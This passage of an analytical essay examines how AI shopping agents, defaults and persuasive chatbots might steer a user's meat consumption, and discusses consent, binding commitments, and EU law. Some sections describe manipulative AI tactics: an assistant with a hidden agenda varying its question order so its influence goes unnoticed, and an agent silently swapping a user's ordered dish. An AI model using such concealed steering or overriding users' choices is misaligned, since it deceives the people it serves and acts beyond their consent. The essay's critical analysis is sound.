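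Ardesch and colleagues introduce vegetarian defaults as a way to help people who struggle to act on their intentions. They then praise defaults for working on people who oppose changing their diet, citing the experiment in Denmark and the Netherlands. The same display case may do both, but a wish to eat less meat can't justify the display's effect on people who don't have that wish.

After hearing the results, the canteen stopped selling meat altogether. The researchers mention this as a sign of the study's practical value, but the ban also undermines part of the case for the default, which they had recommended as preserving freedom of choice. Customers who accepted having to ask for meat may have objected to losing it. The survey found little resentment of the default, but it took place before the ban and so couldn't show how customers felt about the ban itself.

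A menu's designer can also change what people eat by choosing which dishes to offer. *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* describes a method for redesigning menus that combined a language model with mathematical optimisation. In a hypothetical restaurant, the new menu cut the emissions from people's choices by 79% without making them less satisfied with the set of dishes on offer. A customer who sees only the new menu doesn't know what the designer removed. The three accounts of manipulation barely apply here, because removing a dish limits her options without exploiting a weakness in how she chooses.

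### Why defaults work on people

*Do green defaults reduce meat consumption?* (Meier, Andor and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies that tested 16 changes to menus or portion sizes. Almost all of them reduced how much meat people ate. The largest effects came from three conferences in Copenhagen, where the registration form said that the organisers would serve a vegetarian buffet and asked guests to say if they wanted something else. Between 11% and 14% of guests chose a buffet with meat, compared with 88% to 98% when the form made meat the default.

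The review sorts the usual reasons people keep a default into three types: effort, endorsement (they take the default as a recommendation or as what others expect) and endowment (they don't want to give up what already seems theirs). Meier and colleagues think endorsement matters most in these studies, followed by effort. They infer this from comparing the designs, because none of the studies was meant to test these explanations.

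The conferences show how hard it is to tell why a default works. Guests could change the default with little effort, by making a short entry on an electronic form. The wording may have suggested that a vegetarian lunch was the normal choice, or guests may have been thinking about the conference and not paid attention to lunch. By Sunstein's standard, a guest who took the wording as advice was hardly manipulated, but one who overlooked the question may have been. Dana's pre-filled basket resembles the conference form because each determines what a person will eat if they do nothing, whereas most of the menus in the review required the diner to choose or confirm a dish.

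Endorsement might also explain why a default would influence non-reducers more than meat-reducers. Someone who has never thought of eating less meat learns from the menu that others consider a vegetarian dish normal. Dana already knows this, so the menu gives her no new reason to choose one. She needs help with her craving, but Meier and colleagues expect people with a strong preference for meat, including those with cravings, to be less likely to stay with a vegetarian default. If so, the default would help her least on the evenings when she craves meat.

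Some evidence suggests that defaults work better when people don't notice them. Researchers in a self-service restaurant in Utrecht first served meals with 14% less meat and twice as many vegetables without telling customers, who ate 12% less meat. When the researchers later asked customers to choose between the new meals and the usual ones, only 35% took the new version, and meat consumption fell by 5%. The two tests ran on different days and the second offered an extra option, so they don't isolate the effect of knowing about the change. But they suggest that a designer who explains a change should expect it to have less effect, and may be tempted not to explain it.

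A restaurant in Gothenburg listed the vegetarian dish first on its menu and the fish second, and offered meat on request. The share of customers who ordered meat from mammals fell from 46% to 21%. But many switched to fish, so the share who ordered either meat or fish fell only from 97% to 85%. When the restaurant brought back the old menu, orders immediately returned to their earlier pattern. The default changed what people ordered but left no sign that they wanted meat less. That is a serious limitation for someone who wishes to want less meat, not only to eat less of it.

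### Persuasion in conversation

A shopping agent can also give its user reasons and answer her objections, so a conversation may respect her judgement better than a rearranged menu does. But the agent still decides what to talk about. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, points out that an assistant asked for a restaurant may reply by asking whether the user prefers meat or fish. Its questions narrow the choice before it suggests anything. If Dana's agent asked her that, she wouldn't hear about the lentils unless she thought of them herself.

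Banchio's research with colleagues from Stanford and Reddit also suggests that an assistant with its own agenda does better if it varies the order of its questions and recommendations, because it doesn't know the user's tastes and a fixed order will fail with some people. Varying the order makes hidden influence harder to detect. If an assistant always mentioned the most profitable dish first, users might notice and discount the suggestion.

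Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, asked 101 people about their attitudes before and after a short conversation about meat with ChatGPT-4o. Afterwards, participants were less committed to eating meat and less inclined to believe that eating it is necessary or natural, but no less inclined to believe that it is normal or nice.

This preregistered but preliminary study had no control group, so participants may have changed their answers because they had guessed what the researchers hoped to find, or simply because they had spent time thinking about meat. Their view of meat as "nice" didn't change, though. A conversation can supply facts about whether people need meat, but it can't make meat taste worse. Attitudes recorded a few minutes after a conversation are also weak evidence of what people will eat the following week.

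Attempts to change what people eat have had discouraging results. The Humane and Sustainable Food Lab's *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* summarises a meta-analysis led from Stanford University, which combined 41 studies of 112 attempts to reduce how much meat and other animal products people eat. It included only studies that randomly assigned people to groups, had enough participants, and measured what they ate at least a day after the attempt began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. To use an invented figure, if the standard deviation were five meat meals a week, this effect would be about a third of a meal a week.

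The lab concludes that no approach or message is a well-validated way to reduce total consumption. About 85% of the 112 results were not statistically significant in the original papers. A reader commenting on the summary objected that a small effect may still be worthwhile if it is cheap to produce. Seth Ariel Green, who worked on the analysis, agreed that many of the methods probably work a little, but not enough to transform anyone's diet.

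Attempts to reduce only red and processed meat did better, with an average effect of 0.25. The Humane and Sustainable Food Lab warns that people may have eaten more chicken and fish instead. Dana's limit covers all meat, so an agent that persuaded her to give up beef for chicken would not have helped her stay within it.

These small effects seem to conflict with the large ones in canteens and at conferences. Much of the difference is probably due to what the researchers measured. Most studies of defaults record a single meal or a canteen's sales, and only two papers on changing how food is presented met the meta-analysis's requirements. A conference guest who ate a vegetarian lunch may have had a steak that evening. In two of the studies in the review of defaults, researchers found no sign that people made up for the missing meat in the same restaurant or shop, but they couldn't track what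 customers ate elsewhere. When the lab added 22 less rigorous studies, the average effect rose to 0.2, which suggests that weaker methods make these attempts look more successful.

The meta-analysis includes no studies published after 2023, so it offers little evidence about recent AI systems. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether such systems can change what people do. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. The models tried to persuade some of them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects including animal welfare, while a control group talked about something neutral. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their names and email addresses.

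Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed people's attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Giving people a lot of information changed attitudes effectively but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. If the same is true of food, the attitudes that Karakaş and Jaeger measured poorly predict what their participants later ate.

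In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, while the effect on attitudes was concentrated among those who didn't. This is roughly the opposite of what Hielkema and colleagues found for menus. A conversation might therefore mostly help people who already wish to eat less meat, while a default might mostly move those who don't. But signing a petition takes a minute and happens once, while a diet means resisting the same craving week after week. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work still has to test dieting. They also paid their participants, whereas someone ordering dinner may close the chat after one message.

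Combining all the techniques, including appeals to emotion and self-image, raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 16.2 for the information strategy. A designer who wants to avoid manipulation could therefore drop the more questionable techniques and lose little of the effect. The agent might ask Dana on Thursday what she plans to eat on Friday if she comes home tired, and save her answer. She would know what the agent was doing and would make the plan herself.

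### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some kinds of manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the techniques also lead someone to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her, another person or a group of people.

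The Act doesn't define "manipulative", so the disagreements between Susser and colleagues, Sunstein and Noggle could also arise in court. Because an effect on behaviour is enough, a company can't defend itself just by saying it meant the distortion to be helpful. A clearly worded reminder or question wouldn't meet the first condition, nor would an open refusal. The silent swap probably would meet it, since it is deceptive. The unlabelled list and the pre-filled basket are harder to classify.

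However, the harm condition excludes most dietary steering. If Dana gets a vegetable curry she didn't order, she enjoys her dinner less and perhaps loses a few euros. The Act's preamble describes significant harm as important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and one disappointing dinner is far less serious. Harm to chickens doesn't count either, because Article 5(1)(a) protects persons. If an app manipulated its users into eating more chicken, the chickens' suffering would not make the article apply.

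Some cases could meet the condition. If the agent secretly replaced Dana's chicken with a curry thickened with cashews and she was allergic to nuts, the swap could put her in hospital. An agent could also do serious harm by using deceptive messages to restrict the diet of someone recovering from an eating disorder. Harm that builds up over time is harder to judge. An app that manipulated a man with heart disease into eating processed meat every day for years might well damage his health, but a lawyer would have to show that the app, and not his own tastes, was responsible. The article also mentions harm to groups, but doesn't specify whether a very small loss to each of a million users can add up to a significant one.

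A customer who receives the wrong curry has easier remedies. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from misleading consumers into buying decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it doesn't require significant harm. Dana could also complain that she paid for chicken and didn't get it.

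## How consent is given, kept and withdrawn

If Dana had told her agent in January to replace any third meat meal with a vegetarian one, she would have little to complain about when the vegetable curry arrived on Friday, because she would have agreed to it. Several sides of the dispute can accept the underlying view that software may act on a person's reflective wish to the extent that she has authorised it.

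Brown could accept this view because a stated instruction supplies what clicks leave out. Sunstein could accept it because Dana stays free to choose, and Sugden because it limits help to the narrow class of people who want it. It offers less to an advocate for animals, since it doesn't permit steering a contented meat-eater. Nor does it resolve McCord's worry that someone can authorise so much help that she stops deciding for herself. In practice, Dana may also have authorised less in January than the agent's makers suppose, and she may have changed her mind since.

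### Asking people what they want to want

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that a recommender can't respect its users' autonomy unless it learns their meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. Dana's reflective wish is a meta-preference. The paper starts from the problem that recommenders change people's tastes while learning them. A system built to predict what users will do can improve its score by making them more predictable.

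Other researchers have proposed technical fixes for this. One is to base recommendations on the preferences a user would have had if she had never used the recommender, which removes its incentive to change her. Another is to penalise the recommender for "unnatural" changes, meaning those that random recommendations would not have produced. Ashton and Franklin object that such fixes ignore whether the user welcomes the change. If Dana's agent gradually gave her a taste for lentils, the second fix would penalise the agent even though she would be delighted.

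Ashton and Franklin sort likes and dislikes by whether the person approves of having them. Dana's chicken is a "guilty pleasure", because she enjoys it and wishes she didn't. Owen, the lapsed vegetarian who wishes meat didn't disgust him, has a "guilty hatred". But a guilty pleasure doesn't imply a plan to give it up. They use the term "conative preference" for a wish about one's future tastes. For example, one of them wishes to like mushrooms because he feels he is missing out. A man can feel guilty about eating bacon for years without having any such wish, so an agent that knows only about the guilt has to ask what he wants to do about it.

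People also care how their tastes change. Dana might be glad to lose interest in chicken because she had learned to cook lentils well, but not because her agent kept showing her photographs of slaughterhouses. Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it should ask her before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content in advance. Such changes are hard to predict for food, since nobody knows how a month of lentil recipes will affect a particular person's appetite.

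Their other suggestion is easier to carry out. A recommender could show a user the tastes it has inferred and the past choices it inferred them from. If it has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals and she disagrees, it can treat those choices as an anomaly instead of a new taste. Dana's agent could point out that she has ordered chicken on four Fridays and ask whether to plan her meals accordingly. If she says no, it can ignore those Fridays when it makes suggestions. Her correction applies to what the agent learns from her orders and gives it no reason to refuse her next chicken order.

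Ashton and Franklin argue for a position but report no experiment, and they acknowledge a gap in it. A recommender that must obey meta-preferences could try to change them. For example, a supermarket that earned more from lentils than from meat could spend January persuading customers that they wished to eat less meat, then act on that wish for the rest of the year. Meta-preferences seem to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both. It is unknown how easily software could change meta-preferences.

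### Arranging one's own defaults

In Ashton and Franklin's proposal, the user answers questions from the software. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, give the user more to do, arguing that people can use nudging techniques on themselves, which they call self-nudging. Someone who loves chocolate spread can keep it in the fridge, so she has to wait for it to soften. Someone who worries about the climate but finds it hard to change her diet can stick a chart of emissions from different proteins on the fridge door.

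To nudge herself, a person needs to know how her surroundings affect her behavior and how to rearrange them. Reijula and Hertwig illustrate this with Odysseus. The goddess Circe told him about his weakness to the Sirens, singers who lured sailors to their deaths, and gave him a way to cope with it. He had his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax.

Circe warned Odysseus about the Sirens and let him decide whether to hear them while tied to the mast. The makers of a shopping agent could likewise tell Dana that tired people tend to take the first dish on a list, and let her decide whether vegetarian dishes should come first on weekday evenings. If they reordered the list themselves because she had said she wanted to eat less meat, that would be an ordinary nudge, using knowledge she lacked.

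Self-nudging also helps with an old complaint about nudging, that a choice can be easy to reverse in principle but hard to reverse in practice. Critics add that the most effective nudges may be the ones that hardly anyone reverses. Reijula and Hertwig answer that a self-nudger decides how hard it will be to go back. Because she restricts only her own freedom, she may even remove options altogether, which a nudge by definition doesn't do.

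There is less evidence that self-nudging works. Reijula and Hertwig describe a study of people who subscribed to boxes of organic food. Many had noticed that what they bought in supermarkets didn't match their intentions, and most believed the boxes helped them follow through. But people who keep paying for a service are likely to speak well of it. Reijula and Hertwig present most of their own examples as untested illustrations and note that few people stick with voluntary methods of self-control.

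They also accept that such tools favour the part of a person that plans. Jon Elster, the philosopher whose *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is the classic study of self-binding, warned, among others, that too much discipline can make people rigid and joyless, as it does misers. Schelling judged in 1985 that people more often need help making rules for themselves than protection from their own rules, and Reijula and Hertwig agree. They are probably right about a limit of two meat meals a week. But someone with an eating disorder might ask an agent to enforce stricter and stricter limits, so the agent's makers can't assume that a user's instruction is always reason enough to obey.

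### From a remark to a commitment

Statements about diet differ in how much they authorise an AI to do. The table separates four kinds that Dana might make.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the agent may do | What it still may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark | "I felt bad after that burger." | Ask, once, whether she would like help | Change her suggestions |
| Goal | "I'd like to eat less meat." | Suggest vegetarian dishes when she hasn't named one, and offer to set a rule | Interfere when she names a dish |
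| Standing instruction | "At most two meat meals a week. Remind me if I go over." | Count her meals and remind her | Use a method she didn't mention, such as swapping dishes |
| Binding commitment | "Don't order a third, even if I ask you to." | Refuse, on the terms she set | Extend the terms, or make them stricter |

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent to the use of personal data as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of what a person wants. This standard also fits dietary help well. Dana's limit specifies the number of meals but not what should happen when she reaches two. An agent that responds with the most forceful method available does so without her consent.

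A goal is the easiest kind of statement to read too much into, because it sounds like a request for action. A friend who hears that Dana would like to eat less meat might cook her a bean stew, but he wouldn't send back the chicken she ordered at a restaurant. The agent should be at least as careful, because it can't see her reaction as the friend can.

A binding commitment needs the most care because it lets the agent act against Marta's later requests. People make strict resolutions in the first week of January, or after a film like the one that upset her, so the agent could wait a day and ask her to confirm before it starts refusing to order meat. It should also tell her that she could still order meat in other ways, such as by telephone, and let her name exceptions for illness or guests.

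### "Just order the chicken"

Dana has already eaten two meat meals when she asks for a chicken curry on Friday. The agent mentions her limit, and she replies, "Just order the chicken." She may mean that she has given up the limit, or she may be making an exception for tonight and expect the limit to apply again next week. Or she may be giving in to the craving that led her to set the limit. She may not be sure herself which it is.

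The agent can avoid some mistakes by treating the order and the limit separately. It can order the chicken and leave the limit in place until she changes it. This is what she wanted if she meant an exception. If she had dropped the limit, she only gets an unnecessary reminder next week and can cancel the limit then. Deleting the limit on hearing those four words would do more harm, because if she had just had one bad Friday, she would get no help in the following weeks and might not notice why.

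This solution fails only if Dana was lapsing and had asked the agent to resist her. Philosophers call such requests Ulysses arrangements, after the Latin name for Odysseus. When he heard the Sirens, he begged his men to untie him, and they rowed on. They were right to ignore him because he had told them in advance that he would beg and what to do when he did. They also couldn't hear the song, so they could judge the danger better than he could. Finally, the danger was deadly and would end once the ship had passed the island.

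Dana's Friday has little in common with this. Unless she made a binding commitment, she never told the agent to expect this plea. The agent can't judge better than she can whether the curry is a mistake. If it is, she will feel some regret and can eat lentils tomorrow. The analogy holds only in that she made a prior request, so the case for resisting her depends on how clearly she made it.

For Elster, a person binds herself only if she sets up something in the outside world that will later make her act as she planned. On this account, neither Dana's private resolution nor a reminder she can dismiss with a word binds her. An agent that will really refuse binds her a little, but only within its own app.

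Schelling gives the example of women who want to give birth without gas. If the hospital keeps no gas in the delivery room, the staff don't have to decide whether a plea for it during labour is sincere. Dana could similarly ask for an agent that can't buy a third meat meal. The agent wouldn't have to interpret what she says on Friday, but it couldn't help her if she had changed her mind for a good reason, so she would need another way to buy dinner.

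### Four rules for Friday

Settling the matter in January would be even simpler. When Dana sets her limit, the agent can ask what it should do if she later wants to exceed it, and offer four rules.

| Rule | What happens on Friday | Help if she is lapsing | Harm if she has changed her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest word wins | The agent orders the chicken | None | None |
| Confirm once | It asks whether she wants a third meat meal, and orders it if she says yes | Some, if she had lost count or was acting on impulse | A few seconds |
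| A delay she chose in advance | It orders the chicken after, say, 20 minutes, unless she cancels | More, if the craving passes | A late dinner |
| No override until Monday | It refuses, and lets her change the limit on Monday | The most, unless she orders elsewhere | Up to three days of refusals |

A rough calculation can compare the effects of a question, a delay and a refusal. The British reducers regretted about 46 of every 100 meat meals they ate. Suppose people would regret the same share of 100 orders over a limit. Suppose also, using invented rates, that a question stops 20% of the orders people would regret and 2% of the others, while a delay stops 40% and 10%. Finally, suppose nobody gets round a refusal by ordering elsewhere.

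| Rule | Regretted meals prevented (out of 46) | Wanted meals lost (out of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| The latest word wins | 0 | 0 |
| Confirm once | 9 | 1 |
| A delay she chose in advance | 18 | 5 |
| No override until Monday | 46 | 54 |

The delay prevents nine more regretted meals than the question does, but it also blocks four more wanted ones. Leaving aside the irritation of waiting, it is the better rule if preventing a regretted meal is worth at least half as much as a dinner the person really wants. Refusing until Monday prevents 28 more regretted meals than the delay does, but blocks 49 more wanted ones. That is worthwhile only for someone who cares at least 1.75 times as much about avoiding a regretted meal as about getting a wanted one. Some people do, and they should choose the refusal. On these figures, a company that imposed it on everyone would do more harm than good unless most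 of its customers felt that way.

The delay has a drawback, since a hungry person will still be hungry after waiting twenty minutes. It may work better for changes to the limit than for individual meals. Dana could decide that she can always have tonight's chicken after one question, but that any change to the limit takes effect the next morning. She would then keep control of her dinner but couldn't immediately drop the limit because of a craving.

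If a user never chose a rule, the safest one is for the agent to ask her once to confirm. This helps a user who has lost count and hardly delays one who has changed her mind. The agent should word the question neutrally and not repeat it, because slanted or repeated questions can be manipulative.

Some people do want firmer rules. In *Digital Addiction*, a 2022 experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, 78% of participants kept binding screen-time limits they had set themselves. Only one gambler in 900 used the panic button that Sugden describes, perhaps because locking an account is a more drastic step than setting a daily limit on an app. Neither figure measures how many people would let an agent refuse them a meal.

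### When people are asked first

Surveys suggest that people are more comfortable with help they have agreed to. For *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, Lemken, Wahnschafft and Eggers (2023) described five food nudges to German adults, each in two versions, and analysed 409 responses. Participants rated how acceptable each version was from −3 (full rejection) to +3 (full acceptance). Three of the comparisons are relevant to Dana's agent.

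| Original version | Changed version | Mean acceptance, original | Mean acceptance, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An online shop fills the customer's basket with climate-friendly groceries, which she must remove one by one | The shop asks whether she wants a pre-filled basket, and she can empty it with one click | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| A vegetarian menu is on the table, and guests must fetch the menu with meat from the counter | One menu is on the table, with the vegetarian dishes on the first page | −0.01 | 1.51 |
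| Regional milk carries a 10-cent donation unless the customer objects | The cashier asks whether she agrees to the donation | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The share of people who completely rejected the pre-filled basket fell from about 23% to 10% when the shop asked first. But the changed version also made the basket easier to empty, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the drop came from asking. The other comparisons suggest that ease of opting out matters a good deal. Acceptance of the vegetarian menu rose even more, although the restaurant didn't ask guests first and only removed the walk needed to opt out. Asking customers about the donation made no significant difference, perhaps because few people mind giving ten cents.

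Participants always rated the changed version straight after the original, which may have exaggerated the contrast. They also judged descriptions rather than using a shop. Lemken and colleagues found that people disliked a nudge mainly when it seemed to limit their freedom, and that their own eating habits hardly affected their ratings. Approval in a survey is different from consent. If most Germans would accept a pre-filled basket, a shop has a reason to offer one, but it still has to ask each customer, including the one in ten who would reject it outright.

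Asking people to reflect may also make a default more effective. In *Sustainable dietary choices improved by reflection before a nudge* (2023), Sanchayan Banerjee, Matteo Galizzi and their colleagues tested several ways of encouraging greener meals in an online experiment with 3,074 people. The most effective was inviting people to make a pledge before showing them a menu with a green default. Adding the pledge cut the emissions from the meals people intended to order by a further 40%. According to *Designing plant-based defaults to maximize uptake while minimizing reactance* (2026), a plan for a later experiment, defaults that were openly explained did no worse than unexplained ones. This is encouraging for designers who fear that explaining a default will ruin its effect, as may have happened in the Utrecht restaurant. But the participants only stated what they would order, and these may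 not be the meals they would choose if they had to eat them.

In a smaller experiment by the same team, reported in *Immediate backfire?* (Banerjee, Galizzi and Mourato, 2023), 611 people in the United Kingdom considered a pledge to eat sustainably. Some then chose their own nudge to help them keep it. Others took the pledge and then got a green default that the researchers had picked. The default backfired among people who already intended to eat sustainably in the near future, which suggests a risk for the people an agent like Dana's is supposed to help.

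One explanation is that people who have just made a promise resent someone else taking charge of it. If so, the agent should let Dana choose the method as well as the goal, as Reijula and Hertwig recommend. The evidence for the backfire is thin, however, because it appeared in only one group of participants and faded once the researchers accounted for longer-term intentions. Banerjee and colleagues themselves advise policymakers not to be discouraged by it.

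Unrequested help can also backfire. In *Defensive Reactions to a Meat Reduction Intervention*, Graça, Fanter and colleagues (2026) divided 1,070 British meat-eaters into four groups. One group read a prompt to consider how eating meat might conflict with their concern for the environment, another got practical suggestions for cutting down, a third got both and a fourth got neither. The suggestions made people less willing to cut down on meat. Both the prompt and the suggestions increased reactance, the urge to resist that people feel when they think someone is pushing them.

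These participants were ordinary meat-eaters who hadn't asked for a plan. *Don't Tell Me What To Do!*, a summary by the research group Faunalytics, notes that the results may not apply to people already open to eating less meat. The irritation may also not last, since the study measured reactions right after a brief prompt. But it is still a good reason to answer a passing remark about a burger with a question instead of a meal plan. Dana, who did ask, might welcome a plan for Friday evening. The agent can offer her one and drop the subject if she declines.

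### Expiry and renewal

Consent can also become outdated. A limit that Dana set in January may still describe what she wants in March, but by the following January she may have forgotten it. If she has, an agent that keeps applying the limit is relying on her inertia, as it would be with a default she never chose.

A French trial gives some idea of how long a resolution lasts. In *The "Eat Less Meat" one-month challenge*, Marty, Biehlmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 366 university students who were willing to eat less meat. Each chose a limit of zero, three or six meat meals a week, which had to be below their usual number. About half took the challenge in February, with recipes, weekly emails and an Instagram account for support. The rest waited until June.

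During the challenge, the February group ate 67 grams less meat a day than before. Their reduction was 34 grams larger than that of the waiting group, who had evidently begun to eat less meat, or to report eating less, before their own challenge started. Three months later, the February group was still eating 50 grams a day less than at the start, but the difference from the waiting group was no longer significant. By then, about 31% of the students had dropped out of the study.

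The trial didn't test renewal, so it can't show whether a second month would have restored the effect. Its design is still a good model for an agent because the students chose their own limit and knew when it would end. Dana's agent could ask at the end of each month whether she wants to keep two meals, change the number or stop. Asking every week would be a nuisance, and asking only once a year could leave a change of mind unnoticed for too long. The agent should also check with her after events such as a pregnancy or an illness that affects what she can eat.

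The agent then needs a rule for when she doesn't answer. Continuing the limit will keep helping people who have lost interest, but ending it will take help away from people who still want it and are merely busy. The rule could depend on how forceful each power is. Reminders could continue without an answer, since they barely inconvenience her, while the power to swap or refuse dishes would end unless she renewed it.

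If the company earns more on vegetarian dishes, it has a reason to word the renewal question so that she says yes, or to promote vegetarian food in the last week of the month. Ashton and Franklin worry about this kind of manoeuvre, in which a system gets permission by changing what people want to want. As a precaution, she could write the question herself when she first sets the limit. She might choose "You asked me to check whether two meat meals a week still suits you", which gives her no new reason to continue.

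### Records of what the agent did

Dana can't renew her consent sensibly unless she knows what the agent has done under it. If she has authorised it to swap dishes, it should keep a log she can read. An entry might record that on Friday at 7.10 pm she asked for a chicken curry, that the agent ordered a vegetable one under the rule she set on 12 January, and that it cost €1.50 less. Each entry should also record any commission the company earned on the swap.

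Such a log would help her catch mistakes. She might find that the agent had been counting fish as meat, or that it had replaced a chicken soup she wanted because she was ill. The log would also show whether the agent had started doing more for her over time. If the February entries are all reminders and the May entries include swaps, she can ask when she agreed to the change.

A log can easily turn into a list of failures. *Effectiveness of an Online Programme to Tackle Individual's Meat Intake through SElf-regulation*, a randomised trial, reviewed lapses more gently. Participants set their own goal and picked actions from a list of 26, planning each day when and how they would do one of them. The next morning the programme asked whether they had managed it and, if they hadn't, invited them to consider what they could do differently. The AI could similarly note in Dana's log that she goes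 over her limit mostly on Fridays and offer to suggest a quick dinner for that day, without adding up her broken resolutions.

### Leaving without reproach

Withdrawing consent should be as simple as giving it. If Dana set her limit by typing one sentence, she should be able to cancel it by typing another. The agent shouldn't ask her to justify herself, show her how many weeks of progress she would lose, or bring up the welfare of chickens unless she asks. She should also be able to withdraw part of her consent, for example by keeping the reminders and ending the swaps.

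Once a user withdraws her wish to eat less meat, the agent should stop acting on it. It should not keep her old limit in memory and go on listing lentils first on the assumption that she will be grateful later. That is harder to defend than acting on a wish she never stated, because she has given the agent an explicit answer. The agent can offer once, some time later, to help her try again, but it should not ask every month.

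The GDPR supports part of this by requiring that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. But the rule covers consent to the use of personal data, and a company may have another legal basis for using the data, such as needing them to fulfil a contract. So the rule doesn't directly settle whether Dana can cancel a refusal that she asked the agent to keep up until Monday. If the agent relies on her consent to keep a record of her meals, however, she can withdraw that consent on Friday night. Without the record, the agent can't tell whether her count has reached two, so the refusal would presumably end as well.

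The law tends to weaken Ulysses arrangements, in which people bind their future selves. Reijula and Hertwig note that in many countries people can't make such agreements binding, for example by banning themselves from casinos. This protects people who have changed their minds, but it takes away an option from those who wanted to be held to their word. That loss is small when an agent orders dinner, because a determined user can always order from another app. The agent's refusal works mainly by giving her a moment to think, and a short delay would do the same.

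The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms that rank what users see to explain, in their terms and conditions, the main factors that determine the ranking and any options users have for changing it. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily where the ranking appears. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, must also offer at least one ranking that isn't based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's preferences. A delivery marketplace would normally count as an online platform under the Act, but a supermarket that sells only its own stock might not. It is less clear how the duties apply to an agent that shops on a user's behalf.

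A ranking without profiling lets Dana avoid personalised steering, whether towards chicken or towards lentils. But it doesn't use her past orders or her limit of two meat meals a week, so it can't help her keep to that limit. The Act doesn't require any platform to offer a ranking based on what a user has said she wishes to want.
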